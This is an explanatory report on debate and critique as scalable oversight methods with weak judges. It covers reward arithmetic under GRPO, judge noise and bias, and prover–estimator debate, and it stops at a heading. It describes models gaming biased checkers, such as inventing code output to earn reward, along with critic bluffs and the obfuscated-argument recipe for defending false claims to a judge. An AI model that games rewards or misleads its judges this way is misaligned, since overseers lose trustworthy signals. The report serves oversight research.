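# Debate and critique with a weak judge: how the evaluator's feedback limits what the other side can learn

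## Debate, critique and the weak judge

Debate and critique are methods for supervising an AI system on work that its supervisor cannot reliably check alone. In both, a strong model presents arguments or objections to a judge, which can be a person or another AI model, and developers train the strong model on the judge's verdicts. A weak judge is one that is less capable at the task than the models it judges. Both methods belong to a wider research area called scalable oversight. *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (2026) quotes a 2022 definition of the area by Bowman and colleagues as "the problem of supervising systems that potentially outperform us" on most of the skills a task requires.

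The problem arises in reinforcement learning, which developers use to refine a language model after it has learned to predict text. The model writes answers, a person or a program scores them, and the training algorithm makes answers like the high-scoring ones more likely. When people do the scoring, the method is called reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), and it depends on their being able to tell a good answer from a bad one. When they can't, the algorithm still rewards whatever they approve of, so a convincing wrong answer is rewarded as much as a right one. In Quanta Magazine's *Debate May Help AI Models Converge on Truth*, Julian Michael, a computer scientist then at New York University, asks how people can supervise a machine on work they could not do themselves.

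### From critiques to debate

*AI safety via debate* (Irving, Christiano and Amodei, 2018) sorts tasks by how much a human supervisor can do. A person can demonstrate some tasks, and can judge others without being able to perform them, such as a robot's backflip. Other tasks are harder still, because an answer may have a flaw too subtle for the person to notice unaided. The obvious remedy is to have a model point out the flaw.

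That remedy works to a degree. In *Self-critiquing models for assisting human evaluators* (2022), people who examined model-written answers without help found something to criticise in 54% of cases. With model-written critiques, they found something in 78%, and their average rating of the answers fell from 5.6 to 4.9. The biggest increase was in minor flaws, but they also found more of the serious ones.

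A critique can also be wrong, and a person who missed the flaw in the answer may well miss the flaw in the critique. Irving and colleagues proposed letting the exchange continue until it reaches something the person can judge. In the simplest version of their game, two AI agents see a question and each states an answer. They then take turns making short statements, and a human judge reads the whole exchange and picks a winner. The game is zero-sum. Neither agent is assigned a position to defend, so both may give the same answer.

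"AI safety via debate" gives the example of two agents, Alice and Bob, debating where someone should go on vacation. Alice says Alaska. Bob says Bali, which sounds warmer, so the judge leans towards Bob. Alice objects that the traveller's passport won't arrive in time for Bali. Bob answers that the expedited passport service takes only two weeks. The exchange stops when one side no longer expects to change the judge's mind. The agents follow a single line of argument instead of listing all the considerations for and against each place. The hope is that the line two strong opponents choose is good evidence about all the lines they left out.

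Debate depends on what Irving and colleagues call their central claim, that "it is harder to lie than to refute a lie." They treat this as an empirical claim that may hold in some settings and fail in others. They also offer an analogy from complexity theory, in which a judge with modest computing power can settle very hard questions by watching ideal debaters. OpenAI's *AI safety via debate* (2018), the announcement accompanying the paper, compares the judge to a jury listening to expert witnesses. It also concedes that "humans might simply be poor judges", either because they cannot follow even the simplest disputed point or because they believe what they want to believe.

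### One round, from question to reward

Most recent experiments use an asymmetric form of debate, in which one model proposes an answer and another criticises it. *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF* (Kenton, Janzer and colleagues, 2026) includes several rounds from training runs at Google DeepMind, one of which is short enough to follow in full.

The problem is to find every *x* such that log₂*x*, 1 + log₄*x* and log₈(4*x*) are consecutive terms of a geometric sequence. The proposer writes *y* for log₂*x*, which turns the terms into *y*, 1 + *y*/2 and (2 + *y*)/3. In a geometric sequence the square of the middle term equals the product of the outer two, so *y*² − 4*y* − 12 = 0. Then *y* is 6 or −2, and *x* is 64 or 1/4. The proposer checks both values (64 gives the terms 6, 4 and 8/3) and rules out the case where the first term is zero.

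Next the critic reads the question and the solution and writes a short objection. It argues that the proposer stated its condition only for a non-zero first term but then applied it to every *y*, and so never proved that 64 and 1/4 are the only answers. The objection is a bluff, because the proposer had dealt with the zero case separately. The judge reads the question, the solution and the objection, reworks the algebra and votes for the proposer.

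A single vote would give a noisy reward, so Kenton and colleagues sample the judge eight times and take the average. If six of the eight votes go to the proposer, the proposer's reward is 0.75 and the critic's is 0.25. The reinforcement learning algorithm then updates the model using these rewards, with small deductions for such things as overlong critiques. The researchers have an answer key, but they use it only to measure how the training is going.

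In another printed round the critic is right. The question asks for the smallest possible product of two sums, *x*/*y* + *y*/*z* + *z*/*x* and *y*/*x* + *z*/*y* + *x*/*z*, where *x*, *y* and *z* are positive and the two sums add up to 8. The proposer gets about 15.86 by giving the first sum a value that no positive *x*, *y* and *z* can produce. The error isn't obvious, because the true minimum is about 15.97. The critic identifies that exact step, and the judge votes for the critic after a long and rather meandering calculation.

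The two objections sound almost the same. Both say the solution is wrong and claim to have found a "single, outcome-changing error". A judge that went by tone would have rewarded both critics alike, because only the mathematics shows which objection is valid and which is a bluff.

In these runs, one model plays both proposer and critic under different prompts, and the algorithm updates it for its work in both roles. The judge is a separate model that the researchers freeze, meaning they leave it unchanged throughout. This is the usual arrangement, and Irving and colleagues already used it in 2018. They argued that training the judge and debaters together would make a particularly bad test, because it assumes access to the truth during the game, which debate is supposed to do without. Other set-ups train only the proposer against a fixed critic, or train a critic in its own right. The party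 that learns may be a debater, a critic or a prover (a model that argues for a claim piece by piece). This report calls it "the questioning side" because it puts something to the judge and learns from the judge's response.

### Debate at the time of use and debate as training

The word "debate" covers two rather different uses of the same exchange. In the first, a user wants a question answered now, so two models argue about it and the judge's verdict serves as the answer. Debate succeeds here if the judge is right more often than it would have been alone.

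In the second, the exchange produces rewards for training, and the developer wants a better debater. Irving and colleagues had this use in mind, and they note that after training the agents can stop once they have stated their answers. In *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF*, a blog post about the DeepMind experiments, Brown-Cohen and Kenton likewise say they would keep only the proposer's first answer at deployment. They compare the critic to a highly motivated defence attorney who argues the case whatever the facts. They would count the protocol as working even if the critic lies, so long as the proposer's first answers are correct and aligned.

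So the two uses need different measures. Arcadia Alignment, a research group that studies how debaters change when they optimise against a judge, takes proposer accuracy as its final measure and treats judge accuracy as secondary. Much of the earlier evidence is about judge accuracy. In *On scalable oversight with weak LLMs judging strong LLMs*, Kenton, Siegel and colleagues (2024) ran about five million model calls across nine tasks without training any debaters. They called their results a proxy for what training would do, because in theory debate gives accurate supervision only after the debaters have converged in training.

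A judge's accuracy is a loose proxy for how much a critic can learn from its verdicts. A judge might know enough to reach the right verdict on most questions but give nearly the same verdict whatever the debaters argue. It would look excellent in use, but a critic trained on its verdicts would learn next to nothing about which objections are worth making, because good and bad objections would get the same reward.

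### Consultancy, RLAIF and RLVR

To test whether an opponent helps, researchers can compare debate with consultancy, in which one model argues to the judge unopposed and the judge may ask it questions. In the standard form, researchers assign the consultant its answer, which is wrong half the time. Kenton and colleagues (2024) present this setup as a worst case of RLHF, in which human feedback does not distinguish right answers from wrong ones, and acknowledge that it is probably an easy baseline to beat.

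Open consultancy lets the consultant choose which side to argue, which is closer to how a model in training would behave. In the 2024 experiments, judges were about equally convinced whether the consultant had chosen the right answer or the wrong one, so a reward based on how convinced they were would reinforce the consultant's mistakes as well as its correct answers. Adding an opponent made the judges much better at noticing a wrong choice, but somewhat worse when the choice was right.

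Training experiments compare debate with a baseline and an approximate ceiling. The baseline is reinforcement learning from AI feedback (RLAIF), in which an AI judge supplies the reward. Debate training with an AI judge is technically also RLAIF, but in these comparisons the name usually means the version without an opponent, where the judge sees only the answer. The ceiling is reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR), which replaces the judge with an answer checker, so the reward doesn't depend on a judge's opinion. This is also why so many of the experiments use mathematics. Problems with known answers can be graded without debate, but they let researchers measure how much of the gap between the RLAIF baseline and the ceiling is closed by adding an opponent.

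One reason to use an AI judge is cost. *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* (2026) describes human labels as expensive and machine labels as brittle, and treats debate as a way to get better labels from a judge weaker than the model it grades. Brown-Cohen and Kenton add that a single attempt at a long task can run to millions of words or word fragments, far too much for people to read quickly. They expect each generation of models to be judged largely by its predecessor. For debate, this is still a forecast. *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* reports no documented case of a leading AI company using scalable oversight protocols in production.

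### How experimenters make a judge weak

Experiments have to simulate the situation that worries people, in which a supervisor is far less capable than the system it supervises. In 2018 the available models were mostly weaker than people, so Irving and colleagues gave their debaters more information than the judge instead of better reasoning. The debaters saw a handwritten digit, while the judge, a small image classifier, saw only the pixels they revealed. The judge named the right digit 59.4% of the time when it saw six random pixels. When an honest and a dishonest debater chose the six pixels, each having committed to a digit in advance, the honest debater won 88.9% of the time.

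Later experiments with language models used the same idea but hid a text, so that the debaters could quote from an article the judge could not open. This setup, called information asymmetry, is easy to arrange, but it creates an unusual kind of weakness that disappears once the judge is given the article. In the 2024 DeepMind experiments, judges that could read the article did better than judges that heard a debate about it.

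Alternatively, the judge can see everything but be less capable, often because it is a smaller or older model. Carro, Mester and colleagues (2026), in *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not*, used Claude Opus 4.5 for the debaters and a range of less capable models as judges, along with people who had no expertise in the subjects debated. Researchers can also weaken an existing model. In part of their 2026 work, Kenton and colleagues switched off the judge's step-by-step reasoning and limited its visible response to fewer than fifty words, so that it could hardly solve the problems itself.

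It matters whether an experiment's judge is weak because it lacks information or because it lacks skill. A judge that can't see the article has to get its facts from the debaters. In the 2024 experiments, verdicts were more sensitive to the debaters on hidden-text tasks than on tasks where the judge and debaters had the same information. A judge that lacks skill can ignore the debaters and trust its own poor guess, or fail to follow a good objection. It can also be too weak to be useful. The smallest judge in those experiments, Gemma 7B, did better on the tasks without hidden text when it answered alone than when it had read a debate.

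### What the questioning side gets to see

In *Towards a Theory of Learnability via Debate*, Lechner, Pathak and colleagues (2026) argue that theorists have mostly analysed the debate game for a judge the debaters already know, and have neglected debate's role as a training method. In each round of their own model, a question arrives, the proposer predicts a yes-or-no answer, the two debaters argue, and the judge returns a verdict. The true answer is recorded, but the debaters never see it. They start out not knowing how the judge decides, and have to learn both this and the truth from verdicts alone. They may not find a winning strategy for the true answer even if one exists.

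Mistaken verdicts make this considerably worse. Lechner and colleagues prove that for any constant *d* above 1 there are problems that a learner with a faultless judge can master after *d* mistakes, but on which *k* corrupted verdicts force a number of mistakes that grows in proportion to *d* times *k*. A learner that saw the true answers, with *k* of them corrupted, could keep its mistakes close to *k* over a long run. These are worst cases, and a language model already knows a good deal of mathematics before this training, so the bound doesn't predict the result of any particular experiment. But the model's reward gives it similarly limited information. The critic that bluffed about the geometric sequence received only a number between 0 and 1, and wasn't told that the zero case had been covered. The critic could learn something about sound criticism from that number only if the judge would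 have given a better objection a different number because it was better.

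## How a judge's answer becomes a training signal

A reward of 0.25 means little by itself, because it would be a good result for a bluff against a correct solution but a bad one for a valid objection to a wrong solution. Training algorithms therefore sample several responses to the same prompt and compare their rewards.

### From verdicts to advantages

Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO) is the standard algorithm of this kind. The model writes a group of responses to one prompt, often eight, and the judge gives each a reward. GRPO calculates each response's advantage by subtracting the group's average reward from the response's reward, then dividing by the standard deviation of the group's rewards, a measure of their spread. It then changes the model's parameters to make responses with positive advantages more likely and those with negative advantages less likely. This is called a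 policy-gradient method, where "policy" means the model being trained.

Suppose a proposer writes eight solutions and the judge accepts two. The accepted solutions get a reward of 1 and the other six get 0. The average reward is 0.25 and the standard deviation is about 0.43, so each accepted solution has an advantage of 1.73 and each rejected one −0.58. If the judge had accepted only one solution, its advantage would have been 2.65. *Spurious Advantage Hidden in GRPO* (2026) gives the general rule: an accepted response's advantage is the square root of the ratio of rejected to accepted responses. A rare answer that is right by luck therefore gets disproportionate weight, as does a wrong answer that is the only one the judge accepts.

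If the judge accepts all eight solutions, or rejects all eight, every reward equals the average, so every advantage is zero and the group adds nothing to the update. *GRPO, Dr. GRPO, and DAPO Are Three Operations on One Number* (Bay and Yearick, 2026) gives the update for the cases in between. When the judge accepts *k* of *G* solutions, the update points from the rejected solutions towards the accepted ones, and its size is proportional to √(*k*(*G* − *k*))/*G*. For a group of eight, that factor is 0.5 for an even split and 0.33 for a single acceptance.

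Unanimous groups are common even with a reliable checker, because some problems are too easy or too hard for the model. Bay and Yearick put their share at 44% for groups of eight on a collection of 215,608 mathematics problems. Xin (2026), in *Are Verifier Errors Independent Within a GRPO Group?*, found that about 65% of nearly 25,000 groups of eight from a small Qwen model were unanimous. Xin adds that the parameters can still change when the advantage is zero, because GRPO usually includes a penalty for drifting from the original model (the KL penalty). That change doesn't depend on the judge's assessment of the responses.

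Larger groups help when the model is sometimes right and sometimes wrong, because they are more likely to contain both right and wrong responses. In *Gradient Starvation in Binary-Reward GRPO* (2026), all the responses received the same verdict in 69% of groups of four, and doubling the group size raised accuracy on school-level mathematics problems from 28.4% to 81.7% for one variant of the algorithm. Larger groups don't help if the judge gives every response the same verdict.

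### Why an accurate judge can be a slow teacher

The arithmetic above depends on differences between rewards, but people usually assess judges by their accuracy. Razin, Wang and colleagues (2025) show in *What Makes a Reward Model a Good Teacher?* that high accuracy does not guarantee large differences. They study RLHF in which the judge is replaced by a reward model, a model trained to predict human preferences. Their key quantity is reward variance, which is half the average squared difference between the rewards of two responses that the model in training is likely to write.

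Razin and colleagues prove that the time needed to raise the expected reward by a given amount grows at least as fast as the variance of the reward to the power −1/3. If the variance is a thousand times smaller, the minimum time is about ten times longer. This holds however accurate the reward model is. A reward model can rank every pair of responses correctly and still give them almost the same score, which leaves the model being trained with almost no signal to learn from.

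They tested this on Pythia-2.8B, a small language model, using a strong existing reward model's scores as the "true reward" in place of human preferences. One of the rewards they trained it on ranked every pair exactly as the true reward did, but they had compressed its scores to a variance of 0.111. Five imperfect reward models ranked only 59% to 66% of pairs of Pythia's own outputs correctly, but their scores had variances between 0.314 and 0.630. Training on the perfect ranker raised the true reward considerably more slowly than training on the imperfect ones. After one pass through the training prompts, improvement in the true reward had a correlation of 0.83 with variance and −0.28 with accuracy on Pythia's own outputs. A measure combining variance and accuracy had the highest correlation, at 0.94. These correlations are rough because they come from only seven reward signals.

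A reward model needs to be accurate as well as have a large variance. In another of their experiments, the reward model with the highest variance produced the largest gains in its own reward, but those gains didn't carry over to the true reward because the model was inaccurate.

The main experiments also used an algorithm that subtracts an average without dividing by the standard deviation. GRPO does divide by it, which would stretch the squeezed scores back out. That is useful if the small differences are real, but with an AI judge they may not be. Suppose eight critiques get scores of either 0.50 or 0.51, and the extra hundredth is due to chance. The division gives them the same advantages as scores of 0 and 1, so the model takes a full-sized step in an arbitrary direction.

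### The gap between correct and wrong answers

A simple model shows how much of the difference between rewards has to do with correctness. Suppose the judge accepts correct answers at a rate TPR (the true positive rate) and wrong answers at a rate FPR (the false positive rate). With a reward of 1 for acceptance and 0 for rejection, a correct answer earns TPR on average and a wrong one earns FPR. The gap between them is the Youden index:

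*J* = TPR − FPR

If a share *p* of the model's answers is correct, the average reward is *p*·TPR + (1 − *p*)·FPR. Subtracting this average from the expected reward for each kind of answer leaves (1 − *p*)*J* for a correct answer and −*pJ* for a wrong one, where *J* = TPR − FPR. So *J* multiplies the whole signal, and the judge's overall tendency to say yes cancels out.

Suppose a judge gives *n* verdicts on correct answers and *n* on wrong ones. The difference between the two averages is about *J*, and its standard error is √(*v*/*n*), where *v* = TPR(1 − TPR) + FPR(1 − FPR). For the difference to stand out from chance by being twice its standard error, *n* must be about 4*v*/*J*². If *v* stays the same, a judge with *J* = 0.1 must give (0.9/0.1)² = 81 times as many verdicts as a judge with *J* = 0.9.

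The weaker judge's verdicts are also more scattered in practice, so 81 is somewhat low. For example, one hypothetical judge accepts 95% of correct answers and 5% of wrong ones, while another accepts 55% and 45%. The formula gives about 200 verdicts of each kind for the second judge and less than one for the first. A value below one can't be taken literally, but it means that a single comparison is usually informative.

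At *J* = 0, correct and wrong answers receive the same reward on average, and the updates change the model at random. When *J* is below zero, wrong answers receive more reward on average, so training makes the model worse.

In *Rate or Fate?*, Rad, Filom and colleagues (2026) tested these predictions by training a three-billion-parameter Qwen model to write Python programs. They checked each program with unit tests and then flipped some of the results at random. Before training, the model solved about 12.8% of the validation problems. The results below are averages over five runs, measured after two passes through the training problems.

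| *J* | Wrong programs accepted | Correct programs rejected | Validation problems solved |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.0 | 0% | 0% | 20.8% |
| 0.7 | 20% | 10% | 18.6% |
| 0.3 | 0% | 70% | 16.0% |
| 0.3 | 70% | 0% | 14.6% |
| 0 | 50% | 50% | 13.4% |
| −0.1 | 60% | 50% | 0.16% |

The model improved at every positive *J*, hardly changed at zero, and at −0.1 lost almost all of its ability to solve the problems. That drop is surprisingly large for a checker only slightly worse than a coin toss. Rad and colleagues suggest that the failing model may have written longer and longer answers that hit the length limit and scored zero, which would have lowered the effective *J* further.

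The two rows with *J* = 0.3 also show that accepting wrong answers did more harm than rejecting correct ones. *The Illusion of Diversity* (2026) reports the same pattern on a smaller scale. Accepting 10% of wrong answers lowered a small model's average score from 48.4 to 46.8, while rejecting 10% of correct ones lowered it only to 47.8.

Rad and colleagues summarise their theory as "rate, not fate", meaning that as long as *J* is above zero, a lower *J* slows learning without changing where it ends. They estimate that *J* = 0.5 roughly doubles the number of steps. The number of steps scales as 1/*J* in their analysis, rather than 1/*J*² as in the sampling argument, because they average out the chance errors and count only the effect of smaller steps. With real batches, both the chance errors and the smaller steps matter.

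Their experiment stopped after 1,410 steps with the noisy runs still behind, so it doesn't settle whether those runs would eventually catch up. They also switched off the KL penalty. Under their equations, training with the penalty on settles at a level that depends on *J*. Gupta and Joshi (2026) conclude in *Checking the Checkers*, a survey of 58 studies, that longer training alone does not necessarily close the gap.

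The survey also gives an idea of *J* for real checkers. On a standard set of mathematics problems, a rule-based checker rejected 10.4% of correct answers and accepted no wrong ones, so its *J* was about 0.90. A language model in the same role rejected 16.2% of correct answers and accepted 33.6% of wrong ones, for a *J* of about 0.50. *J* can also change as the model being judged improves. Gupta and Joshi cite a checker without reference answers that caught 68% of wrong answers from weak models but only 17% from strong ones.

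### What a critic needs from the judge

So far, *J* describes what a proposer can learn. A critic needs something else from the same judge.

A judge that accepts 90% of correct solutions and 20% of wrong ones, whatever the critic says, has a *J* of 0.7, which is plenty for the proposer to learn from. But if the critic writes eight critiques of one wrong solution, the judge rejects the solution 80% of the time after each critique, whether it is precise, vague or irrelevant. The critic therefore can't learn from the judge's verdicts which critiques are better.

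That teaches the critic nothing, but its training would still look active. All eight single-vote verdicts agree in only about 17% of groups. In the other 83%, the verdicts differ by chance, and the algorithm reinforces whichever critiques were lucky. The critic does get higher rewards on wrong solutions than on correct ones, but the algorithm compares only critiques of the same solution, so that difference disappears when it subtracts the average.

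The critic's training depends on the judge's responsiveness, meaning that its verdict on a given solution changes when the critique changes. Responsiveness can be measured by swapping one critique for another on the same solution and seeing how much the acceptance rate changes. The change also has to be in the right direction, so the critic's counterpart to *J* is the rate at which the judge rejects a wrong solution after a sound objection minus the rate at which it rejects the same solution after an unsound one. The same sampling arithmetic applies, with this gap in place of *J*.

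A judge that does poorly on its own can still train a critic. Suppose another invented judge accepts half of all solutions, right or wrong, when it reads them alone. Its *J* is zero, so a proposer would learn nothing from its verdicts. After a bluff it still rejects half, but after a valid objection it rejects 85%, which gives a critic a gap of 0.35 between valid objections and bluffs. Once the critic has learned to find real errors, the judge accepts only 15% of wrong solutions. It still accepts 50% of correct ones, because the critic can only bluff about those. The proposer can now learn from a *J* of 0.35, which comes entirely from the critic's objections. This is roughly how debate is supposed to make up for a weak judge.

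The two invented judges are an example of a general result that Razin and colleagues prove. A reward model can give clearly different scores to one language model's responses and nearly identical scores to another's, so the best reward model depends on which model is in training. In their experiments, different language models improved most under different reward models. A proposer and a critic write very different kinds of text, so one judge is unlikely to always suit both.

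### Four faults, and which of them more votes repair

A judge's verdicts can be a poor training signal because they are constant, noisy, unresponsive or biased. One judge can have several of these problems at once, and collecting more votes removes some of the noise but does not fix the other faults.

Constant verdicts are the same for every response, so every group is unanimous. The average of eight identical votes is the same vote again.

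A noisy judge favors correct answers on average, but its individual verdicts vary by chance. If a judge accepts 60% of correct answers and 40% of wrong ones, the gap is 0.2, while the standard deviation of a single vote is 0.49, more than twice as large. Averaging eight independent votes on each answer leaves the gap at 0.2 and cuts the standard deviation to 0.17, so it made sense for Kenton and colleagues to sample their judge eight times per round.

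An unresponsive verdict doesn't depend on the critique, though it may be right about the solution. Averaging many such verdicts removes the lucky wins and losses, which stops the critic from learning from chance, but it can't make good critiques earn more reward than bad ones.

A biased judge consistently rewards something other than correctness, such as length or a confident tone. Averaging its verdicts makes the problem worse in a sense, because the learner gets a clearer signal of that bias.

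Taking more votes fixes noise only if the judges err independently, and AI judges often don't. In *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, Kohli (2026) had nine models from seven families classify 1,000 pairs of sentences by whether the first implied the second, contradicted it or did neither, and compared their answers with the majority view of 100 people. The average correlation between the judges' errors was 0.39. The effective number of independent votes from *k* judges with an average correlation φ is *k*/(1 + (*k* − 1)φ), so these nine judges were worth 2.18 independent votes. Adding more equally correlated judges could not raise that number above about 2.6.

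Kohli estimates that nine independent judges with the same individual error rates would have reached about 94% accuracy by majority vote. The real panel reached 72.0%, while its best member alone reached 71.8%. All nine judges were wrong on 51 of the 1,000 items.

*Agreement Overstates Evidence* (2026) finds a similar correlation of 0.42 between leading judges from different companies, on a test where they pick the better of two responses. The correlation between a leading judge and a smaller open-weight one was only 0.07, so a mixed panel may be more useful than a uniformly strong one. Neither result covers repeated votes from a single model, which probably share even more errors because a model that can't follow a step is likely to fail on it every time.

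Errors can also be correlated across the responses in a group. Xin compared four rule-based checkers and estimated a correlation of 0.53 between the errors a checker makes on eight answers to the same problem. At that correlation, eight answers provide about as much information as 1.7 independent ones. Some of the correlation may arise because some problems are harder than others.

Clustered errors can harm learning less than scattered ones. Plesner, Guzmán and Athalye (2026), in *An Imperfect Verifier is Good Enough*, trained an eight-billion-parameter Qwen model on short programming tasks and corrupted 10% of the verdicts in different ways. The best validation score was 0.891 when they flipped all the verdicts in a group and 0.864 when they flipped verdicts on single responses, compared with 0.900 for clean training. Flipping a whole group exactly reverses its advantages, so if this happens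 with probability *p* below one half, the average advantage is multiplied by 1 − 2*p* and keeps its direction. Flipping single verdicts distorts the comparison between responses within the group.

Plesner and colleagues also replaced the tests with AI judges. A 30-billion-parameter judge raised the model from 0.487 to 0.871, and a 4-billion-parameter judge raised it to 0.704. They ran each judge only once and can't say which of the judges' properties made the difference.

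### Errors that the learner can find

A model can learn to trigger a judge's bias, whereas random errors stay random however the model changes. In *Delay, Plateau, or Collapse*, Egashira, Vero and colleagues (2026) trained small models on sums such as 332.419 − 993.538 + 740.756 and deliberately gave the checker a bias, such as accepting any response that contained a particular word.

Gupta and Joshi report that accuracy reached 85.6% with a clean checker, levelled off at 64.3% when the password was "Certainly", and fell to 0.6% when it was "python". Models that learned to say "Certainly" still mostly did the sum properly afterwards. Those that learned to say "python" wrote code and then made up its output, so the reward reinforced a method that produced wrong answers.

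Another checker accepted answers that were close to correct. By about step 50 it was accepting nearly every wrong answer the model produced, so nearly every response in a group earned the same reward. The advantages vanished, and learning stopped well short of what clean training achieved.

Error rates measured at the start of training didn't predict any of these results. When Egashira and colleagues made the checker stricter, so that it accepted close answers on only one side of the correct one, it made fewer mistakes at first but training went worse, probably because the model learned to aim too high or too low. *J* has the same weakness as a predictor, because it describes the judge's behaviour on the responses the model writes when *J* is measured, and training changes those responses.

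Systematic rejections of correct answers were less harmful. When one checker rejected every correct answer written in English, a Qwen model learned to answer in Chinese and kept improving.

Using a perfect checker on every tenth step mostly eliminated the plateaus, but preventing a collapse required one on every second step. Even then, the models usually kept using the trick when it carried no penalty.

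In their survey, Gupta and Joshi find that the structure of a checker's errors matters more than their rate. Random errors mostly slow training down, while errors the model can learn to exploit cause plateaus and collapses. They also caution that 44 of the 46 studies that trained a model used one from the Qwen family, mostly on mathematics.

### How much depends on the learner

Models react very differently to the same poor feedback. In *When Can LLMs Learn to Reason with Weak Supervision?*, Rahman, Shen and colleagues (2026) trained Qwen and Llama models on mathematics, science and graph puzzles, replacing some of the correct answers with the model's own most common wrong answer. In mathematics and science, the Qwen models kept their gains with up to 70% of the answers wrong. The Llama models got worse once half the answers were wrong, and so did the Qwen models on the graph puzzles, which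 bear little resemblance to their earlier training data.

On mathematics, Llama's training reward looked almost the same however much of the answer key was wrong, which suggests that Llama was memorising answers. When trained on only eight problems with a correct key, Llama came within 1% of its maximum reward after 55 steps, by which point it had gained 10.8 points on a separate mathematics test. A Qwen model specialised in mathematics took 302 steps and gained 29.7 points.

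Rahman and colleagues trace the difference to whether a model's written reasoning supports its answer. To test this, they trained a basic Llama model on about 52 billion more tokens (word fragments) of mathematical text and then on worked reasoning. After that, it learned from eight problems, from an answer key that was 70% wrong, and from a reward based on agreement among its own answers. An experiment with a weak judge can therefore stall because of the model being trained, so a plateau alone doesn't show that the judge caused it.

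A rising score doesn't prove that the judge's verdicts caused the rise. Gupta and Joshi describe an experiment in which random rewards raised a Qwen mathematics model's score on a popular test by 21.4 points, compared with 29.1 for correct rewards. Llama and OLMo models gained little or got worse. Researchers disagree about the cause. Qwen may have seen the test questions before, or the algorithm may amplify habits the model already had. A run with random rewards is therefore a sensible control.

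### Calibrated and useless

Some judges give a probability instead of voting, and researchers usually assess those by calibration. A judge is calibrated if, for example, 70% of the claims it rates as 70% likely are true. Calibration guarantees very little about how good a judge is as a source of rewards.

Suppose 70% of a set of claims are true and an estimator gives every claim a probability of 0.7. The estimator is perfectly calibrated, and its Brier score, the average squared difference between the stated probability and the outcome, is 0.7 × 0.3² + 0.3 × 0.7² = 0.21. But it has no resolution because it gives true and false claims the same probability, so using that probability as a reward always produces an advantage of zero.

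Suppose a second estimator gives half of the claims a probability of 0.9 and the other half 0.5, and that 90% of the first half and 50% of the second are true. This estimator is also calibrated, but its Brier score is 0.17. The Brier score equals the calibration error plus *b*(1 − *b*) minus the resolution, where *b* is the share of claims that are true. The resolution measures how much that share varies between the estimator's groups of claims. Here it is 0.04, which accounts for the whole improvement over the first estimator.

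A third estimator sorts the claims into the same two halves but exaggerates the difference, giving 1 to the first half and 0 to the second. Its Brier score is 0.30, worse than that of the estimator that always gives 0.7. But it scores true claims 0.48 higher than false ones on average, so a model could learn from it. Brier score would therefore rank the constant estimator higher, even though a model could learn nothing from it.

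Good resolution across claims may not be enough to train a prover or a critic. If the algorithm compares several arguments for the same claim, the estimator's number has to change with the argument.

Training an estimator on the Brier score can also push it towards uninformative answers. An estimator that can't tell true claims from false ones gets its best expected score by always stating the base rate, which is 0.5 when half of the claims are true. A prover learns very little from an estimator whose answers all stay close to the base rate.

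## Prover–estimator debate with an estimator that stayed near fifty-fifty

In prover–estimator debate, one model, the prover, breaks a claim into subclaims, and another, the estimator, gives each subclaim a probability of being true. Brown-Cohen, Irving and Piliouras (2025), in *Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate*, set out conditions under which this protocol rewards honest answers. Guan and Hou (2026), in *When Debate Fails*, trained small language models on a version of it, and neither side clearly improved. In the sample debate they print, the estimator's probabilities are all close to 0.5.

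Prover–estimator debate uses an opponent that only gives probabilities because of a problem that turned up in earlier debates between people.

### Arguments whose flaw nobody can find

In ordinary debate, one side points to the weak step in the other's argument and the exchange continues from there, so the honest side has to be able to find the weak step. Barnes and Christiano had people debate physics problems before human judges, and reported in *Debate update* (2020) that a dishonest debater could often build an argument with a fatal error that was very hard for the honest side to find. They called this the obfuscated argument problem.

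Their simplest example concerns RSA-2048, a very large number that is the product of two primes. A quick test proves that it has prime factors without revealing what they are. The dishonest debater claims that it has none, arguing that there are none below some number *X* and none above it. The honest debater knows that at least one of these two claims is false, but anyone who could reliably say which one could also factor the number. Barnes and Christiano doubted that this argument would cause trouble, because the honest proof is visibly easier to check. But as far as they could tell, less obvious versions existed for all the physics questions they were studying.

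They also give a general recipe for defending a false claim F. The debater picks a statement A with even odds of being true, then argues for A and for "if A, then F". Exactly one of the two is false, but an opponent who doesn't know whether A is true can't tell which. The debater then splits both parts the same way, using new even-odds statements, which leaves one false part out of four. After ten rounds of splitting, only one part in 1,024 is false, and an opponent who attacks a part at random will almost certainly pick a true one. Barnes has since said that the recipe may not work for every claim.

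A judge can't just reject long arguments of this kind, because honest arguments can also be long and depend on every step. Whether or not the argument is honest, one debater insists that each step is very probably right, and the other that there must be a mistake somewhere. *An alignment safety case sketch based on debate*, from the UK's AI Security Institute, outlines how debate might help make an advanced system safe, and a solution to this problem is one part of that outline.

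### The rules of the protocol

Brown-Cohen and colleagues changed the opponent's job. Their estimator doesn't have to find the flaw. It only has to state how much it doubts each part, and the prover decides where the debate goes next. A debate runs as follows:

1. The prover answers a yes-or-no question, and the estimator gives a probability *p* that the claim in question is true.
2. The prover calls *p* too low, too high or about right. It also breaks the claim into subclaims that would settle it under an agreed rule, such as "the claim holds if most of these do".
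3. The estimator gives a probability for each subclaim in turn, which can depend on how the earlier ones turn out.
4. A random draw from these probabilities makes each subclaim provisionally true or false. The rule then turns the results into a value *z* for the claim, which is 1 for true and 0 for false.
5. The prover gets a reward, and the estimator gets the same amount with the opposite sign.
6. The prover picks one subclaim, which becomes the claim for the next round.

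Apart from a weight that grows from round to round, the prover's reward is

*s*(*z* − *p*)

where *s* is 1 if the prover called the estimate too low, −1 if it called it too high and 0 if it called it about right. In the last round the judge rules on the remaining claim directly, and that verdict takes the place of *z*. There is also a small opening payment, which the prover gets if its answer matches a random draw from the estimator's first probability.

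Claims are checked against the truth only in the last round. Before that, *z* comes from the estimator's own probabilities, so the reward depends on whether its probabilities for the parts of a claim agree with the probability it gave earlier to the whole claim.

Suppose the main claim is true but the estimator gives it a probability of only 0.1. An honest prover calls this too low. If the estimator then gives the subclaims high probabilities, *z* is usually 1 and the prover earns about 0.9. If the estimator also rates the subclaims low to stay consistent, the prover picks the one the estimator has underrated most and repeats the process with that subclaim. Eventually the estimator has to change its answers or have the judge check them. Later rounds carry more weight, so the prover's gain at that point outweighs its earlier losses.

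### What an honest prover can earn

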